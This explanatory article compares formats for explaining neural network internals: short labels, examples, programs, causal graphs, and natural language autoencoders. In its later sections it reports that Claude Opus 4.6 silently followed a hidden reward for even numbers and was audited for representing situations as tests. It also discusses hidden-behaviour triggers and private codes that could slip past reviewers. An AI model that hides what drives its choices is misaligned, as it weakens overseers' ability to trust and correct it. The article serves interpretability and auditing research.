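# Should explanations of neural network internals be written in words?

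## What is explained inside a network, and in which formats

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings (its weights) are learned from data rather than written by hand. Its builders can therefore follow every step of its arithmetic and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers can express what they find inside a network as a phrase or paragraph in ordinary language, a collection of examples, a computer program, a diagram of causes and effects, or a separate model that predicts what the network will do. They disagree about which format to prefer. The disagreement matters in practice because at least one developer, Anthropic, already uses such findings when it examines a model before release.

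### Activations, neurons and heads

Most of this work concerns language models, networks that take in text and predict how it continues. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Modern language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as keeping a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The list is a few hundred numbers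 long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Researchers also use the word for the number computed by a single unit, such as a neuron.

A layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions. In "the ticket was £45", for example, a head working at "45" can bring in the information that a pound sign comes just before it. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. The feed-forward network handles each position separately and is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*,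 count a neuron as having fired when the result is positive.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 article for general readers, compares studying neural networks with neuroscience. It notes that network researchers have a great advantage because they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But the recordings are lists of raw numbers, which readers can't interpret until someone finds the right components to describe.

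### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are poor units for explaining a network, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), attention heads also often have several unrelated roles, and whole layers are too coarse.

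The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more properties than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each property as a direction in the space of activations. In the lists of numbers that stand for words, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction of their own. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Packing in more properties makes each one look a little like the others, but this does little harm when the properties are rare and seldom turn up together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to squeeze five properties into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were common, but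 began to store more than two when they were rare, in directions that were no longer all at right angles.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give a small example without superposition, with four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and must otherwise split the probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

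Researchers therefore look for features: directions or units in activation space that they treat as standing for one property each. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large fixed dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *f(x)* is the strength of that feature in this activation, and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the total of the strengths. The second penalty drives most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. It included separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

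Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards a feature for making sense to a person. Someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. So even a perfect explanation of a feature explains something that researchers picked out of the network, and they could have divided the network differently.

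### One unit in five formats

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. The choice of format arises in the second step. For example, a hypothetical unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) might fire strongly on numbers that follow a currency sign and weakly on numbers after the word "costs". It does not fire in computer code, even after a dollar sign, which there usually has nothing to do with money (in a shell script, `$1` stands for the first value the user passed to it).

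The shortest description is a label: "prices".

A researcher could instead show a set of snippets, with the unit's activation on the number in each:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| The ticket was £45 | 0.9 |
| a rent of €900 a month | 0.8 |
| lunch costs 12 dollars | 0.3 |
| she was born in 1962 | 0.0 |
| `cp $1 backup/` | 0.0 |

A four-line function does the same job as a rule:

```
def unit(token, previous, in_code):
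    if in_code or not token.isdigit(): return 0.0
    if previous in {"$", "£", "€"}: return 0.9
    return 0.3 if previous == "costs" else 0.0
```

A small causal graph links the unit to what drives it and to what it drives in turn:

```
number at this position     --(+)-->        unit
currency sign just before   --(+)-->        unit
"costs" just before         --(weak +)-->   unit
surrounding text is code    --(-)-->        unit
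unit                        --(+)-->        next word is "per" or "million"
```

Finally, an engineer could train a predictor on recordings of the unit's activations. The predictor takes any text and outputs an estimated activation for every token. On "a fare of ¥600" it might output 0.85, whereas the function returns zero because its list has no yen sign. The predictor's computation may be as hard to understand as the original network's.

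A reader who saw only the label would expect the unit to fire on "forty dollars" or "cheap", and would not guess the exception for code. The snippets show the exception, but the reader has to spot it. The function makes it explicit, but gives a flat 0.9 for the rent of €900. Only the graph covers the unit's effects on the rest of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues note that a description can give the causes of a part's activity or its consequences, and preferably gives both. A longer sentence could also describe the effects shown in the graph, so some of the complaints against words are really complaints against short labels.

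### Format, vocabulary and reader

The question of whether to explain networks in words combines three choices. The first is the format in the narrow sense, that is, whether the explanation is a sentence, table, program, graph or trained predictor. The second is the vocabulary, meaning the concepts used to build the explanation. The label, the function and the graph above differ in format, but all rely on ordinary human concepts such as price, currency and code. If a network sorts its inputs in a way that matches no human concept, rewriting the label as a program will not help, because nobody knows how to write the condition the program needs. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. People would carry digits instead, and researchers understood the network's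 method only in retrospect. Mathematics already had words for that method, but in other cases there may be none.

The remaining choice is the reader, which may be a person, another AI system or an automatic checking procedure. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, since a computer can run them and reproduce every output, but are useless to people. This objection concerns one pairing of format and reader, weights read by people. A single explanation can also have two readers. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) compress activations into a short list of active concepts, which a language model uses to answer questions about behaviour and a person can inspect.

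### How to judge an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees one alongside a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. They conclude that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

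Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A tool could highlight random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input, so it makes more sense to ask how far the explanation can be trusted, and on which inputs.

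Counterfactual simulatability, a more practical standard, measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly". A reader will then expect it to answer yes for penguins, and the experimenter can check by asking it. They score explanations on precision, the share of such predictions that come true, and generality, the variety of inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. A factually correct explanation can still score badly. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon there, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

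A good score may come more from the predictor's general knowledge than from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase remedy in which the predictor guesses the model's answer first without the explanation and then with it, and only the improvement counts. The predictor can be a person or a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports experiments with both.

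An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still get the mechanism wrong, since two different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every input that anyone tries. In an intervention test, researchers therefore change the part being explained and check whether behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A causal graph suggested that a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong, the swap should have failed. One weakness is that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, although the answer came from the original.

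To test the last arrow of the graph, one could set the invented unit to zero while the model reads an invoice. If this does not make "per" and "million" less likely as next words, the arrow is wrong. The result would not count against the label "prices", because the label implies nothing about the unit's effects. Even if the graph passed the test on invoices, the unit might do something else in poetry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, states that a mechanistic explanation always holds relative to a behaviour and a set of examples.

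### The decisions at stake

People who oversee AI systems need explanations for four kinds of decision. The first is whether to release a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the researchers looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Such an auditor does not know in advance what to look for, so the explanations need to cover a wide range of content.

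Researchers can use explanations to investigate a specific odd behaviour. Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Written explanations of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The explanations only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could confirm them against the training data.

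Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model in use among the goals of the field, but the volume of use makes it difficult. Šekrst and Geld observe that a causal graph takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, while a production model runs billions of times a day. No person will read most of what a monitor produces, so readability matters less than speed and a known error rate. Lastly, repairing a fault requires knowing what a component affects. An engineer who wants to turn off the price unit because a chatbot keeps inventing fees has to know what else depends on that unit.

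### The views in brief

Supporters of short labels point out that people often describe complicated decision rules in ordinary language, an observation made in *Natural language descriptions of deep features*, the abstract of a 2021 talk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow descriptions of several paragraphs and check them by having a second model rebuild the activation from the text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think existing words are not enough, which makes a case for coining new ones. Those who prefer examples would show the snippets themselves, because every summary adds its writer's guesses. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, favour programs, which a person can read and a computer can run in place of the part they explain. Supporters of causal graphs argue that behaviour comes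 from parts acting on one another, so no description of a single part can capture it. Huang and colleagues train a system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, because anyone can compare a prediction with what the model then does. On the most radical version of this view, it does not matter whether a person can read the predictor.

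## Short labels in ordinary language

People can read a label such as "prices" in a second, without learning a notation. A researcher who wonders whether a model represents deception can search for that word in the labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and so can an AI agent that audits the model. According to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), researchers and auditors rely on such labels because models contain far more features than anyone could inspect by hand.

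Labels are also cheap to produce. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a language model can label a million features for $200. Human checking is far more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision paper, budgets about $2.20 for three people to check one neuron's label on 180 inputs. At that rate, checking a million labels would cost $2.2 million, so machines have to do most of the checking too, and the case for labels depends heavily on how good the automatic checks are.

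### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both jobs in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university course, describes the procedure.

1. **Explain.** The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and pick the 20 on which a given neuron fires most strongly. GPT-4 reads these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label. For the price unit it might see the £45 ticket and the €900 rent, and write "prices".
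2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the label and some text without activations. It guesses how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The researchers compute the correlation between the guessed and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

Correlation stands in for a stricter test called ablation scoring. Here the researchers overwrite the neuron with the guessed activations while GPT-2 XL is running, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation:

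ablation score = 1 − (change in output with the guesses) / (change in output with the average)

A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. The test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case some labels helped the simulator in ways people couldn't follow.

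According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The method also worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them. Even a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns, as Feldhus and Kopf point out.

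### Precision and recall

Paulo and colleagues later applied the same idea to SAE features but changed the scoring. A typical feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so they care more about whether it fires than how strongly. They treat a label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active in a passage. Precision here is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the classifier finds.

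Suppose the price unit is active on 50 tokens in a sample of 1,000. A reader who has only the label "prices" marks 40 tokens, and the unit is active on 25 of them.

- precision = 25 / 40 = 0.625
- recall = 25 / 50 = 0.50

The 15 false alarms might include "cheap" and "forty dollars". The 25 misses might be salaries, fines and donations, which are also written as a number after a currency sign but are not prices. Overall accuracy would not reveal either problem, because the reader is right about 960 of the 1,000 tokens, and someone who predicted that the unit never fires would still be right about 950.

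EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, illustrates the two kinds of error with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, which gives it high recall but low precision. A label that covers "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow, so its precision is high but its recall is low.

For their two main scores, Paulo and colleagues give a language model the label and ask it yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. Both scores cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

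These tests can overstate a label's precision, though, because they use as many active passages as inactive ones. In the example above, the reader marked half of the active tokens and 15 of the 950 inactive ones. On a test with 100 of each, the same reader would mark 50 active tokens and one or two inactive ones, for a precision of about 0.97. EleutherAI concedes that randomly drawn counterexamples are only a weak test of precision.

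Paulo and colleagues also changed the labelling model's input to 40 passages from across the range of activation strengths, because labels written from the strongest passages alone tended to miss the weaker ones. But a wide sample sometimes leads to a label too broad to be informative. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples the whole range, limits labels to 20 words, and tests them by having a model predict how strongly each document activates the feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still bases each label on at most five top-activating samples.

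Some features are hard to label this way because their pattern is in the model's output rather than its input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that had no simple description in terms of input but made the model write words related to reputation. They labelled such features from the text the model produced when they turned the feature up. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better with this method than features with high scores, so a poor label for a feature's inputs does not show that the feature is meaningless.

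### Two tests of the best-rated labels

Soon after OpenAI released its labels, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited them. It sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the best-rated 0.6%.

Their observation test treats a label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and nothing else. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, close to the figures for "prices" above. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia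 and the Declaration of Independence.

Labels this inaccurate could score above 0.8 because the original scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this can lower the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. With one such text in a thousand, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

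The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron in the way its label suggests. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers take a neuron's value on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, choosing groups of neurons by how well their labels for each concept had scored. On most tasks, though not on numbers, these neurons had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so choosing by label score missed neurons that mattered.

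Huang and colleagues concluded that an engineer choosing which neurons to edit would do about as well at random as by using the labels. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repair a model, but labels like "prices" were never descriptions of a neuron's effects. OpenAI had pointed this out itself, using the example of a neuron that fires on full stops and could be either preparing a capital letter or counting sentences.

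### Whether the words or the neurons are at fault

Huang and colleagues also argue against ordinary language as a format. They grant that it is intuitive and expressive, but much of this flexibility comes from words that are vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. For example, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only toppings. People can clear up such questions in conversation, but a reader cannot ask whatever generated an automatic label what it meant. Researchers could restrict labels to a more precise subset of English, but readers would need training to understand it, and Huang and colleagues think a programming language may then be the better choice.

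The labels may have failed because they described neurons, and no short phrase in any language fits a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Huang and colleagues doubt that single neurons are the right unit, since they found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer. Bills and colleagues had already found that the choice of unit matters. In one layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average, while directions in activation space that they searched for because they would be easier to label scored 0.718. This comparison favours the directions, since the search optimised their score. But Paulo and colleagues did not select features in this way, and the SAE features they tested also scored well above neurons.

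Better units do not make "related to" any less vague, however. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, kept the units fixed and changed only the language. Their notation has separate symbols for an exact string, for the forms of a word and for a category of meaning, and it can combine these or limit them to a context. In it, the price unit might become:

```
[:field currency symbol:][:field number:]
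```

The structured label includes salaries and fines, which "prices" leaves out, but the notation cannot express "except in code". On SAE features from two models, structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two ordinary-language methods. When the labelling model was given different samples of text for the same feature, it produced an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for ordinary labels. This consistency helps researchers spot duplicate features.

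Boggust and colleagues then gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss. Participants did at least as well with the structured label as with the ordinary one on 9 of the 12 features. The ordinary label for an "expected to" feature added that the phrase indicates anticipation, and one participant wrongly assumed that the feature would ignore the phrase when it had another meaning. But a structured label that gave only the category of days of the week led people to write single words such as "Monday", although the feature fired much more strongly in full sentences. Participants needed only a short description and one example to use the notation, so training may be less of a problem than feared, at least for experts. Vague wording can therefore mislead readers, but replacing it did not make the labels much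 more accurate, so most of the error probably has another source.

### Failures in current labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, looked for the source of labelling errors in 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Three specialists each examined between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The researchers estimated that 45 to 51% of the features had good labels, 43 to 46% fired on text too mixed to have a coherent pattern, and only 5 to 9% had a pattern that the labelling models missed.

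This supports the view that the units are the main problem and suggests that SAEs have only partly solved it. The percentages are rough, because the classifier's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful review of 233 features, but all three specialists found the same main cause. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patternless features may be better described by their effect on output. When they replaced the specialists with cut-offs on the automatic scores, 58% of the patternless features in the review passed as well explained.

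Checking features one at a time can also miss arbitrary boundaries between them. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels fitted both features, but someone who relied on the first label to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss "state", the most common exception.

Even a good label may be accurate only on the kind of text it came from. Feldhus and Kopf note that most research on labels uses English. Karne tested labels on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the same words can be written in either script. The test used features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian and had a label describing the sentence's content. In a late layer, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin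 script, and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier.

Karne chose features that had already fired on the English originals, which somewhat inflates the gap between English and Serbian but not the gap between the two scripts. A more general feature may have fired in place of the missing one, so the model may not have lost the content. But an auditor watching only the labelled feature would have missed the content, and could not have foreseen this from the label. Karne suggests drawing the labelling examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond unevenly to equivalent texts.

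## Longer descriptions checked by rebuilding the activation

A label describes one neuron or feature, so any mistake in how researchers divided up the network carries over to the label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs, without dividing it up first. For the activation at "45" in "the ticket was £45", the description might mention prices, a story about travel and a sentence that is about to end.

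Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and it is currently the strongest argument for explaining networks in words. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev describes almost the same design, built independently on a smaller model. Nobody knows what an activation contains, so there are no correct descriptions to learn from. Both projects therefore gave each description to a second model and measured how well it could rebuild the activation from the text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

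### From numbers to words and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, is a complete copy that turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a fixed request to describe an activation and includes a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's initial list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

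The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, which in the main Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description, then multiplies its activation at the last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset. The result, ĥ, is its estimate of the original activation *h*. The reconstructor never receives the original input, so anything specific to *h* has to come through the text.

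Training lowers the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

This number means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the mean activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

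### How the pair learns

If the verbalizer starts as an unmodified copy, it writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off documents at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token. One extract about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary included the need to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty". They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

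Claude saw only the documents, not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They used mostly ordinary documents instead of chat transcripts because they expected Claude to have fewer preconceptions about a model that was not playing an assistant.

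In the main stage of training, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate word choices, and the error doesn't directly show how to adjust them. Instead, it learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely.

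Nothing in this procedure requires the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE was rising. The warm start prevents this at the beginning, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from it later. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the penalty (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for each next token with those it had straight after the warm start. In simplified form:

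reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · (drift from the warm-started verbalizer)

A larger β keeps the prose closer to the style of Claude's summaries but leaves less room to improve the reconstruction.

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 with fewer than 500 tokens of text. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows as training continues. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

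### What the reconstruction score leaves open

Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether the text's claims are true, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements are true. Chalnev adds that the verbalizer only has to write something that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, even if the text does not describe the activation. Since the reconstructor is a copy of the model, a good guess at the original input works well.

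Chalnev's outputs often looked like such guesses. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one activation's description had Sarah giving away marbles, which kept the structure of the situation but lost the particulars. The descriptions were still distinctive enough that their reconstructions could be matched to the right activation in a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but Chalnev regards this mainly as a sign that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

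To measure how well copying alone could score, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs on the same kind of activation. A verbalizer that quoted those 12 tokens would therefore score fairly well without revealing anything that a reader of the original text didn't already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find sentences quoted word for word in their explanations. They note that the verbalizer cannot reproduce the whole input, because they train on passages longer than the 500 tokens available, but the 12-token result suggests that it could score fairly well by copying only a small part.

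Five tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give better evidence than the FVE that the explanations are informative. In each test, the researchers could work out in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. That NLA had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tests, so the FVE may be unreliable for comparing NLAs for different models. The explanations also agreed well with the SAE features active at the same positions, but tended to be more specific.

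### The argument for free text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer ordinary language partly because its vocabulary is open. An SAE's fixed dictionary may lack the concept that matters, but a verbalizer can combine words to describe a situation nobody anticipated when training it.

Researchers also don't need to know what they are looking for. At the start of an audit, they usually have only a vague idea of why a model misbehaved. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers noticed how early the explanations referred to the user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to notice this.

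Researchers can read these explanations directly, whereas they have to study examples to interpret an SAE feature. Another language model can search or group thousands of the explanations. Researchers can also run an experiment by changing a few words in an explanation. The usual alternative, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another and requires a second prompt that differs from the first in just the right way.

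Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe the method's drawbacks. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and the verbalizer may add its own inferences. Chalnev gives the example of an activation from the middle of a calculation. If the verbalizer can recover the preceding text, it may solve the problem while writing the description, so a reader can't tell whether the model had already reached the answer. An SAE applies a much simpler operation and has less capacity to invent things. An NLA also covers only one layer at one position, so it doesn't explain the algorithm that connects layers and positions. Some information may not be expressible in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

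Writing up to 500 tokens about every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of input, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

### Editing the text to change behaviour

If the words in an explanation correspond to something the model uses, changing them and rebuilding the activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the rhyme with "starving rabbit". The explanation at the line break contained "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line.

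The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They put the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ. Then they added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. Because the push uses the difference between the two reconstructions, errors common to both cancel out. With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a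 layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that gave a reward for even ones. Without the code, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the resulting differences over five explanations, and added the average at that token. The model still answered with a number every time, but it gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random push of the same kind.

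Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, that the push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. This would show that the activation influences the choice, but the activation could hold a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, instead of a belief. The behaviour also changed dramatically when the size of the reward in the code changed, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

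Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change of activation that the model responds to appropriately, but an edit could work equally well on a sentence that the verbalizer had got wrong. Still, editing the descriptions achieved more than using short labels to choose which neurons to edit.

### Hidden codes and untidy prose

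Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. For instance, the order of the paragraphs might encode information that a human reader wouldn't notice. The text would look like an explanation, but the reconstructor would use it in ways that had little to do with its apparent meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, then checking whether the FVE fell. These changes preserve the meaning but would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording or order. Each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce such a code, but they have not seen it happen.

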